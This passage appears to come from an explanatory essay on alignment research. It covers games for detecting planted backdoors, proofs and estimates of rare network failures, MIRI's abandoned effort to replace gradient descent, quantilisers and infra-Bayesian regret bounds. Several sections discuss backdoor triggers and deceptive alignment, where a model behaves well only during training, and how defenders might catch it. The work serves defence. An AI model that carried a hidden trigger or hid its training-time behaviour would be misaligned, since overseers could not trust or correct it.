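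Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's, explained in the comments that a faithful version of a network could replace the original without changing its final accuracy. That standard is too weak for security, because if a network fails on one input in a million, a readable version without the failure would have almost the same accuracy. People could study the readable version closely and never learn of the flaw.

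Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the essay, doubted that people could understand powerful systems this way. Olah's team had published findings about the inside of a network by then, but they had inspected its neurons and weights by hand, and Filan didn't expect that method to work for much larger networks. He also pointed out that Go players had learned a lot from the moves of superhuman programs but, as far as he knew, nothing from their internals. Researchers likewise found KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack by training an opponent against it.

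The largest models were still opaque in 2026. Paul Christiano, who returned that year to lead the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example in *Returning to ARC*. GPT-5.6 solves most of the random maths problems he generates, but nobody can predict its success rate by analysing how it works. If people can't yet derive a model's average performance from its mechanism, they are a long way from deriving its worst case. Partial understanding is also weak protection, since a flaw can be in the part that nobody understands.

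*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a flaw in a classifier that no efficient test detects.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked what a defender can still do. They made the defender's task easier. The defender doesn't have to decide whether a model contains a planted flaw, or backdoor, but only whether the input that has just arrived is the one that triggers it. The game has four steps:

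1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from a known class. The function answers every input with "yes" or "no".
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker replaces the original with an altered function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which. The defender can examine the function in full.

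A defence is possible only because the attacker doesn't choose the trigger. Suppose every function in the class answers "yes" to exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could pick the original that answers "yes" to it, then switch to a function that answers "yes" to something else. Whether given the original or the replacement, the defender would almost always see a function of this kind answering "no", and so couldn't tell which it was.

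If computing power is unlimited, the outcome depends on how flexible the class of functions is. This flexibility is measured by the VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best defender's chance of losing is within a constant factor of d × ε, until it reaches one half, which is no better than guessing.

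The defender's winning strategy is to train new functions on the suspect function's answers and have them vote on the input. For example, suppose d is 1,000 and the altered function differs from the original on one input in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs, records the suspect function's answers and fits a new function to them. The sample has about an 82% chance of containing no altered answers, in which case a suitable learning method predicts the original's answer to a new input with at most a 0.5% chance of error. The defender repeats this a few thousand times with fresh samples, and rejects the input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one on it. With this strategy, the defender wins at least 98% of the time.

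It fails if d is a million, because the attacker can start with a function whose answers to a million inputs follow no pattern, and change one of those answers. The other answers don't reveal what the changed one was. Large networks can fit a great many arbitrary answers, so this guarantee would cover only extremely rare flaws in them.

The strategy also generally takes an infeasible amount of computation, but is feasible for any class of functions that an efficient method can learn. Christiano and colleagues proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing on Boolean circuits of moderate size. A large enough network can implement any such circuit, so no efficient defence works for every network.

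Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree asks about one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an endpoint, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, all inputs are equally likely, and the attacker may change at most one answer in a trillion. The defender rejects the suspicious input if the tree asks 20 or more questions about it.

Ordinary inputs rarely fail this test. At most one input in 2²⁰ reaches a given endpoint that deep, so the chance of reaching any of them is below 0.1%. The trigger almost always fails. If it met fewer than 20 questions in both the original and the altered tree, at least one input in 2³⁸ would give the same answers to all of those questions, and the trees would disagree on every such input. That is more than one input in a trillion, so the attacker would have broken the rules.

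This defence runs the tree only once and doesn't learn from examples. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it is based on how the tree reaches its answer. They have few other examples of mechanistic defences, and the obvious way of extending the idea to logical formulas doesn't work, because a trigger can change a formula's answer even when every part of the formula receives a combination of inputs that it often receives.

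### When training produces the flaw

Christiano and colleagues study planted flaws as an analogy for deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only during training. But when training itself produces the flaw, the trigger isn't chosen at random. It depends on the training data and the network's design, so retraining may produce the same flaw, and a vote among the retrained copies would then give the wrong answer. Similarly, Frei and colleagues prove that for a kind of clustered data, one small change to an input fools every network that training is likely to reach.

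Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game, because they have a complete record of how the network was produced. The impossibility proof for circuits depends on the attacker keeping a key secret, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic disguise, though it could well produce a network that is hard to understand in a looser sense.

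A mechanistic defence may also carry over better than retraining. A deceptive model needs some internal process for detecting that it is no longer in training. This process would be active when the trigger appears and inactive on most training inputs, so a defender who could recognise the process wouldn't need to know the trigger in advance.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

People need to know whether an explanation of a network is correct before they rely on it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tries a demanding test of this, using the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network.

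The researchers trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention layer and represented every number as a list of 32 values. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the researchers could run each network on all of them. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The networks use a simple method. The attention layer gives each number in the input a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. The layer then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest usually dominates. Even if the input is 31 and three 30s, the 31 gets about 53% of the total weight.

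Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but the proof is very long. Gross and colleagues shortened it by proving that a network of this kind handles an input correctly if it handles certain simpler inputs correctly, each containing at most three different numbers. This cuts the number of cases from 64⁴ to a small multiple of 64³. Even shorter proofs come from replacing parts of the network with simplified versions and assuming that whatever the simplification leaves out causes the largest possible error.

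The table compares three of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried. The last column estimates how many numbers someone would still need to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, given the explanation the proof uses.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
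| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also simplify parts of the network | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The length of a proof and the accuracy it guarantees together measure how good the explanation is. A vague explanation makes the proof longer because there are more cases to check, and an inaccurate one weakens the guarantee because the proof must assume the worst about any behaviour left unexplained. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues found tighter guarantees for networks that fitted the simplified account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test of any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it.

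The main obstacle to using this on larger networks, as with interval arithmetic, is that worst-case errors build up. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of several matrices that the network multiplies together. The errors were small, but allowing for the worst way they could combine gave a bound orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. For example, suppose there are 100 unexplained errors, each either +1 or −1. If the signs are random, their sum is typically about 10 in size, but the proven bound has to be 100.

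The guarantees are also averages. A network with a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95.31% could still be wrong on up to 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, wants to replace proof with estimates that treat unexplained errors as random. In the example of 100 errors, it would estimate the total error as 10 instead of 100. ARC describes its current aim as learning about a network's outputs more efficiently than by random sampling.

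The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives up Olah's goal of readable code. It accepts that the explanation of a network may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate how the network behaves.

Such estimates could help most with rare failures, because random tests almost never find them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a 256-bit hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but we can easily estimate that output's probability as one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the hash as random.

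Wu and Hilton compared methods for estimating how often small language models output a particular token. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measured the true values with 4.3 billion runs. Each method could use up to 65,536 runs.

The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the output has a probability of one in a million under the original distribution and one in ten under the new one. If each input that produces it is 100,000 times as likely under the new distribution, each occurrence is weighted by 1/100,000, and the estimate is 1/10 × 1/100,000, or one in a million.

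Another method works even if the rare output never appears. It records the network's internal activations on many inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs can provide about 4.3 billion artificial activations. It then counts how many of these would produce the output. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

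Wu and Hilton are still more interested in methods of the second kind, which don't need inputs that cause the failure. Importance sampling works only if it can find such inputs, and training on them is just adversarial training. A method of the second kind could let developers train a model to make a failure less likely even when nobody can find an example of it.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, pointed out that Wu and Hilton, in their comparison, had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which developers of a real system wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu scored the methods without this adjustment and added a method that approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of the activations pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass a stricter one, and so on through six thresholds, the estimate is one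 in a million.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the method that recombines activations could do better, because it tends to overestimate. That bias is useful to someone checking for catastrophic failures, as long as they can tolerate false alarms.

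### Calculating behaviour from the weights

Jacob Hilton's 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* described how ARC had moved from language models to simpler networks with random weights. ARC conjectures that an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, confirmed this in one case. Their networks consist of plain layers of neurons, and the inputs follow a bell curve. The method estimates a network's average output by calculating how each layer changes the distribution of activations, without running any inputs through the network. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the output averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Multiplying such averages by the next layer's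 weights gives the average inputs to that layer. In later layers, the activations are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method also tracks correlations and higher-order corrections. Tracking more of them takes more computation but, in wide enough networks, gives a more accurate estimate.

In networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions of Wu and colleagues' method had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same computation. With four hidden layers of that width, the error was 10 to 100 times lower, and with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues proved that their method is more accurate than sampling at any fixed depth if the layers are wide enough, but the proof covers polynomial neurons and not ReLUs.

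The method also estimated the probability of rare outputs in networks with four hidden layers. For probabilities of around one in 570,000, it had a typical error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as running the network 5,700 times. Running the network on that many random inputs would almost always have produced no such output. The method outperformed every alternative tested down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million.

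Gradient descent can minimise these estimates directly, so an event could influence training even if it never occurs during training. In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate one with 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

A random network is an easy case because it has learned nothing. Training gives the weights a structure that the method doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues think handling it will probably require a record of the training process. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* argues that good estimates of this kind for the most advanced models should make it possible to catch deceptive alignment during training.

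In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano is fairly confident that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon by training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance this will be clear within six to twelve months.

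### What is an estimate worth against a search for exceptions?

An estimate of the probability of failure applies to a particular distribution of inputs. If the estimate is correct and the probability is p, a planner that draws N plans from this distribution has at most an N × p chance of considering one that fails. If p is one in a trillion and the planner draws a million plans, the chance is at most one in a million. More generally, an optimiser that makes no input more than M times as likely as it is under the original distribution can't raise the probability of failure above M × p.

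This is useful protection against a limited search, but an attacker who can find the failing input will use it every time. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of failure over a distribution broad enough to include every input the model could ever receive. Ruling out all failures would then require estimates precise enough to detect extremely small probabilities. If every ten-token prompt is equally likely, a single fatal prompt has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷, whereas the rarest outputs in their tests had probabilities of around 10⁻⁹. Developers would also need a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model could never satisfy it by accident.

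A deeper difficulty is that the estimate treats whatever it doesn't account for as random, while an optimiser looks for cases that aren't random. That is how an attacker defeats the averaging networks that Li and colleagues studied, even though random noise hardly affects them. Likewise, the estimate for a given hash output is one in 2²⁵⁶ even if an attacker obtained that output by hashing an input of their own and can therefore produce it at will. The estimate is reasonable for anyone who doesn't know where the output came from. Wu and colleagues therefore expect estimates for networks that an adversary has chosen to require information about how the adversary chose them.

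Training a network to lower an estimated probability of disaster would put the estimate under similar pressure. Gradient descent might find parameters for which the estimate is too low, just as optimising against a reward model finds answers that the model scores too highly. ARC plans to use its predictions to define a better loss function, so its estimates would have to stay accurate while gradient descent optimised against them.

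## What replacement for gradient descent did MIRI look for, and what became of it?

From 2017 to 2020, MIRI put its largest research effort into finding a replacement for gradient descent, rather than keeping it and trying to make the resulting networks safer by changing how they are trained or inspecting them. MIRI never published the technical details, so outsiders know the programme mainly from updates and fundraising posts in which MIRI explained its motives far more fully than its methods.

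### What MIRI hoped to build

The programme grew out of separate ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had begun a predecessor around 2015. MIRI announced "very preliminary and exploratory" new research in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). MIRI's senior staff had recently come to expect AGI sooner, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any conceptual breakthrough.

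MIRI also noted that if AGI came soon, it would probably resemble existing machine learning. MIRI had started an agenda for making machine learning safe in 2016, but according to its *2017 in review* (2018), the agenda looked "less obviously tractable" than MIRI's other work, and the researchers on it moved to other projects. MIRI was therefore betting on a replacement for gradient descent just as it grew more worried that ordinary machine learning would reach AGI first.

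In 2018, Soares named two themes besides new foundations for optimisation. One was to find parts of thinking that could be "very transparent as cognition". Programmers of older, symbolic AI wrote facts and rules by hand, so people could read them, whereas a neural network spreads what it has learned over many numbers. MIRI wanted reasoning that people could follow, but didn't want to go back to symbolic AI. The other was to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet put into a computer environment, though he didn't say which problems.

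As an example, he said the work might help answer whether there is a "loophole-free" way to limit how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser. Capping the number of options a program may compare would leave a loophole, because a search guided by clues can achieve far more than a blind one in the same number of tries. Developers could use a limit without loopholes to stop a learned optimiser from searching hard enough to break the system around it.

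MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language in which every value has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of words". Before a program runs, a checker rejects it if the types don't fit together. Type theory is the mathematics behind this, and Soares wrote that it often guided how the team thought about its code. MIRI (2019) also wanted recruits who knew dependent types, which can include values. For example, the type of a function that joins two lists can require that lists of lengths m and n produce a list of length m + n. If the programmer's code loses an item, it fails the check.

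In a language that enforces such types strictly, passing the check proves that the length is right for every possible pair of lists, a worst-case guarantee that random testing can't provide. However, an ordinary type checker treats a neural network's parameters as just numbers, so a harmful network passes as easily as a safe one. These tools would naturally appeal to people who wanted transparent optimisers, but MIRI never explained how to get similar guarantees for a system that learns.

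The most clearly described part of the engineering work is Edward Kmett's. Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer whose hiring MIRI announced in 2018, worked on programming languages that would be both fast and suited to strong formal guarantees. Soares thought this was very ambitious but that the world would be better off with such languages.

### How would anyone know it was working?

Soares warned that the new algorithms would not "sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon", and he expected most outsiders to think the work had no practical use. MIRI measured progress by what it called deconfusion, or becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Soares gave the example of infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were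 confused in the same way. By 20, Soares had learned the clearer concepts that later mathematicians worked out, and the questions no longer confused him.

Deconfusion is a reasonable goal for early research, but it makes failure hard to notice. Researchers can test whether a classifier recognises cats, whereas Soares acknowledged that the evidence for progress on deconfusion was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from working demonstrations.

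Soares also acknowledged in a footnote that the easiest way to build an AGI that people could align might be to use descendants of gradient descent. In that case, MIRI's theory would still be useful, because it would help people understand what they were building. So the programme didn't depend on the claim that gradient descent can never be made secure.

### Why MIRI kept the details private

At first, MIRI planned to keep the exploratory work private until at least late 2017. By November 2018, it had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so results stayed inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them.

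One reason was that a good theory of optimisation might help people build powerful AI sooner as well as align it. Soares thought it was very hard to predict what an insight might lead to five or ten years later, so he favoured long delays. He also reported that researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought because they hadn't checked whether ideas there might be dangerous to publish. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would be shared, researchers found they could think more freely.

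Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from early drafts. He compared MIRI's results to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. He thought that most scientists could wait for the equations, and that MIRI would make faster progress if it didn't stop to explain half-formed ideas.

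Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and for donors to judge the work, and researchers elsewhere would give less feedback. Kmett, who has since left MIRI, wrote while there that some of his projects needed too much outside feedback to be done in private. The loss of feedback seems especially serious for a programme with so few practical tests, because outside mathematicians might have found errors that its staff had missed.

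### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

The programme didn't stop for lack of money. MIRI raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency. Its spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to around $6 million in 2019 and more than $7.4 million in 2020. These figures cover all of MIRI's work, and it published no separate budget for the new research.

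In December 2019, MIRI reported that it had added eight research staff in two years and would soon have 20. Soares wrote that progress had been slower than he expected but steady. To show what this felt like, he described realising that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and similar relations, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. But he was disappointed at how much time had gone into clearing up his own confusion. He had expected more exciting results by then, and still thought they would come "reasonably soon".

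A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's statement that the programme had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He described the work he had been most excited about as an attempt to develop practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent.

Soares didn't know whether the team had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. The project stopped partly because it was moving too slowly. He thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, so a project that was too slow was worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed.

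Some staff left, some moved to other experiments and some tried to rescue the programme. Soares and many others still had some hope in the theory and hadn't become more optimistic about the alternatives. MIRI expected that its next projects wouldn't resemble the approaches popular elsewhere.

### What MIRI did next

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and discussing AI risk with other researchers. On a smaller scale, it supported the 2017 programme and its older mathematical research on agents, but it found no technical replacement it wanted to make its main focus.

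In 2023, under its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, MIRI made policy and communications its priorities. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better. MIRI had previously thought a technical solution more promising. It changed its mind because it had lost hope that anyone would find one in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected.

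One MIRI staff member disagreed with the change, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at public campaigning and should do more technical work to support regulation, such as developing safety standards.

### What insiders and outsiders made of it

In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), one MIRI employee, speaking personally, called an ambitious research push "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. The employee probably meant this programme, but the dates given, 2020 and 2021, don't quite match. The employee added that, as one would expect, MIRI's smaller, clearer projects had succeeded more often than its large, vague ones.

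That comment replied to a reader who wanted MIRI to list its outputs and costs so that donors could judge its competence. The employee answered that MIRI deliberately tries unusual projects with a small chance of success, and that it suits donors willing to fund them without a detailed case for each. This fairly describes speculative research, but it does little to help donors judge which unlikely projects are worth funding.

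*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* criticises how MIRI worked with other researchers. It argues that one central organisation, open internally but closed to outsiders, could let the best researchers share ideas without making dangerous ones public. It says MIRI could have been that organisation but didn't live up to its potential.

A researcher MIRI used to fund has blamed its failure on poor organisation, an echo chamber and too little attention to existing work in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. The researcher also regrets that many people concluded all research of this kind was doomed when MIRI in effect declared defeat. These criticisms mainly concern MIRI's published mathematics, so they may not explain what went wrong with its private work.

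The best-known outside critique of MIRI's research is about an earlier agenda, "highly reliable agent design", which aimed at complete, principled descriptions of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, assessed this agenda in 2017. He gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping people to build aligned AI, supposing that it matured and researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered his estimate to about 10% when he took other research into account. He knew of no case where people had used such a description to fix or design a real AI system.

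Dewey's figures therefore can't be used to estimate the chances of replacing gradient descent. His central worry, that advanced AI wouldn't fit MIRI's theories, still partly applies, because Soares described the new work as closely continuous with the old. A replacement for gradient descent could solve this by producing systems that did fit, but only if developers were willing to use it. MIRI wasn't trying to match machine learning for speed or convenience, so even a successful replacement might have had few users.

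Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's unusual approach to research, but came to see a stronger case that it had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, and aimed to fund about half of MIRI's budget. In 2020, it gave $4.38 million, or nearly 60% of what MIRI spent that year.

### How much does the failure count against a replacement?

If a project was always a long shot, its failure shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. Suppose you thought there was a 50% chance that a practical replacement for gradient descent was possible, and a 10% chance that MIRI would find it if so. After the failure, the chance that one is possible falls only to

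0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47%

If you had given MIRI a 50% chance of finding it, the result would be 33%. Outsiders can't narrow this down much, because even Soares didn't know whether the theory was at fault, and MIRI published neither the theory nor the experiments. The secrecy also makes the failure less useful to others, who can't learn which approaches to avoid or look for a fixable mistake.

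The failure to find a replacement isn't evidence that gradient descent is safe either. MIRI's complaint about opaque systems could be correct even if nobody ever finds a better way to build AI.

It does leave the case for a replacement without an example. Even a small working prototype would have helped, because people could have attacked it to see whether it had fewer exploitable flaws than a trained network. They would have needed to test this because transparency alone may not be enough. The hand-designed algorithms that Sofer and colleagues attacked were fragile even though their designers understood every step. The employee who defended MIRI's bet in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* also understands Yudkowsky to think that alignment would be hard even for a machine built entirely from thoroughly understood parts.

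## Can learning theory supply an optimiser with proven bounds?

MIRI never showed that a replacement for gradient descent would be more secure. Learning theorists instead start by defining a learner or decision-maker exactly and proving a limit on the harm it can do or the reward it can miss, and only then ask whether anyone could build it.

### Choosing at random from the best one per cent

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser, an agent that deliberately optimises less hard. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an ordinary optimiser whose task is to win money on the stock market. The optimiser might cause a crash, because its objective covers only the money.

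A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trades human brokers would make. It ranks these actions by its objective and picks at random from the best fraction, q. If q is 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of what brokers would do, and the more common trades in that group are still more likely to be picked.

The bound on harm follows from how the probabilities change. Let P(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Actions outside the best fraction get a probability of 0. Those inside have a total probability of q under P, so the quantiliser divides each by q to make them add up to 1. If several actions tie at the edge, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shares the remaining probability among them in proportion to P. So Q(a) is never more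 than P(a)/q. If the harm c(a) is never below zero, then

average harm under Q = sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ sum of P(a) × c(a)/q = (average harm under P)/q

Suppose a broker's trade does an average of $50 of damage to other people. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser's trades do at most 100 times as much damage on average, or $5,000 each. The same factor applies to probabilities, so a disaster that brokers would cause once in a million trades happens at most once in 10,000 of the quantiliser's trades.

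The bound holds for any objective, even one that an enemy wrote to rank the most harmful trades first. A penalty on KL divergence gives weaker protection. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can raise an answer's probability from one in 10¹² to one in 1,000 with almost no increase in the penalty, but a quantiliser with q = 0.01 can't raise it above one in 10¹⁰.

The bound is weak when some rare trusted actions are extremely harmful. Suppose one in 10,000 of the brokers' trades would start a crash costing $10 billion, and the rest do no harm. The brokers' trades then cause an average of $1 million in harm each, so the bound for the quantiliser is $100 million per trade. Its expected harm reaches this bound if starting a crash is profitable for the trader, because the trades that do so then rank at the top and make up 1% of the quantiliser's choices. Over 100 trades, it has a 63% chance of causing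 at least one crash. If one trade in 100 would start a crash, the quantiliser might choose only those trades.

Benefits also can't offset harms in the proof. If half of the trusted actions do $100 of harm and the other half do $100 of good, the average is zero, but the quantiliser may pick only from the harmful half. This matters because complicated actions often have distant side effects, both good and bad, and c includes every harm in full.

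The bound also weakens when an agent quantilises each step of a plan separately. With three decisions and q = 0.01, a harmful sequence can become 100³, or a million, times as likely. To keep the factor at 100, the agent has to rank whole plans and choose among them once.

### What a quantiliser costs

A quantiliser gives up some performance for the bound. If the scores of trusted actions follow a bell curve, the best 1% average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million would be about 4.9 above. A smaller q gives better scores but a weaker bound. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares lowering q to turning a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. It also points out that a quantiliser has no special reason to make its successors quantilisers.

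It is also unclear where a trusted distribution would come from. One critic considers random computer programs, where an n-bit program has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantiliser with q = 2⁻ⁿ then does at least as well on its objective as the best n-bit program, so it could be as dangerous as a powerful optimiser that fits into n bits. With q = 0.01, n is less than seven, and a program that short can't do anything dangerous or useful. To be both safe and useful, a quantiliser needs a distribution that already contains good ideas, and people's behaviour is the obvious source.

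A related method protects against errors in the reward itself by having the agent choose at random among states with a high reported reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) covers agents for which the reported reward is false in some states. Suppose 1,000 states have a reported reward of at least 0.9, but the true reward is 0 in 50 of them. An agent that chooses at random among the 1,000 gets a true reward of at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 on average. An agent that goes to the state with the highest reported reward may end up in one of those 50 and stay there, getting a true reward of 0.

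Developers already use something close to a quantiliser when they keep the best of n answers, as Gao and colleagues did. An answer can be chosen only if it is one of the n candidates, so choosing the best raises its probability by a factor of at most n. Keeping the best of 100 answers therefore has the same bound as a quantiliser with q = 0.01.

### Regret when the agent can't describe the world

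In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy looks for agents with proven bounds on regret. An agent's regret is the reward it misses while it is learning. Suppose one slot machine pays $1 on 60% of plays and another pays it on 50%. Someone who knew this would earn $600 on average from 1,000 plays. A learner who spends 200 of those plays on the worse machine would average $580, so the regret is $20. If regret grows more slowly than the number of plays, the average regret per play shrinks towards zero.

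Most regret bounds assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. This assumption is doubtful if the environment contains other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may be too complex to belong to it. If it is, and Alice and Bob both use such a strategy, both of their assumptions are false.

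Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020, allows a hypothesis to leave part of the world undescribed. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution for what follows each action. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of distributions, and the agent picks the action with the best worst-case expected value:

value of an action = lowest expected reward over all distributions in its set

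For example, a courier can take a road that always pays 5, or a bridge that pays 10 when it is open and 0 when it is closed. A harbour master decides whether to open the bridge, for reasons the courier can't work out. The courier knows only that the chance it is open is between 30% and 80%. In the worst case the bridge pays 3 on average, so a courier who chooses by the worst case takes the road. A courier who used a single estimate of 55% would expect 5.5 from the bridge and take it, even though the harbour master could keep the true chance at 30%.

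The courier may also have to learn which set is right. If the chance is actually between 60% and 80%, the worst-case value of the bridge is 6, and it becomes the better choice. Regret in this setting is

T × (best worst-case value under the true hypothesis) − expected total reward over T rounds

So the courier is compared with someone who knows the true range but not what the harbour master will do within it. The courier doesn't always need to learn the range. If the bridge turns out to be open 70% of the time, crossing it pays 7 on average, and it makes no difference that the harbour master could have been less helpful.

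This kind of bound is close to what the security claim requires, because it holds even if a very powerful opponent chooses the distributions from within the set. It also guarantees less, since a courier who always takes the road earns 5 a day and has no regret when the range is 30% to 80%, even if the bridge was open often enough that taking it would have earned 8.

### How far the algorithms have come

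Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved regret bounds that grow with √T for a large class of such problems, in which the agent repeatedly makes the same kind of choice. Alexander Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extended the theory to a wider setting that includes reinforcement learning with a limited number of states. Neither paper gave an algorithm guaranteed to run in a reasonable time.

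*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for one special case. In this case, actions and outcomes are lists of numbers, and each list must lie inside a ball. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the action to the average outcome, and the adversary can choose any distribution of outcomes that satisfies them.

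Their simpler version works as follows:

1. Start with a small set of outcomes that the adversary is assumed to be able to produce.
2. Choose the action whose worst outcome within this set is best.
3. Repeat that action for n rounds and average the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the set, enlarge the set to include it. Otherwise leave the set alone. Return to step 2.

If the average lies inside the set, the action has yielded nearly as much reward as the agent expected, and the loss from random noise is about √n for the block. If it lies outside, the agent may have lost up to n times the largest possible reward, but it has learned something. Each enlargement increases the volume of the set by a constant factor, so there can be only a few. The total regret is roughly n plus T/√n, which is lowest when n is about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the regret is about 10,000, ignoring constants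 and logarithms.

A second version stops a block as soon as the outcomes look wrong, instead of always waiting n rounds. This lowers the regret to about √T, or 1,000 over a million rounds, and no algorithm can do much better. Kosoy and Pathak mostly proved the weaker bound themselves, and report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T when they gave it their notes.

Small changes to the problem make it intractable. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes are lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, as probabilities do, instead of points in a ball. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known efficient method. It also becomes NP-hard if the actions can fill any shape with flat sides, or if the equations are slightly more complicated. In these cases, even an agent that knew the true hypothesis would struggle to work out the best action. In another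 example, choosing the best action is easy once you know the hypothesis, but learning the hypothesis is still intractable.

The efficient result covers repeated choices in which the agent's actions don't affect later rounds, and its equations are linear, so it is far from describing an AI system that makes plans. A 2026 paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, extends the approach to reinforcement learning, where actions can have lasting effects.

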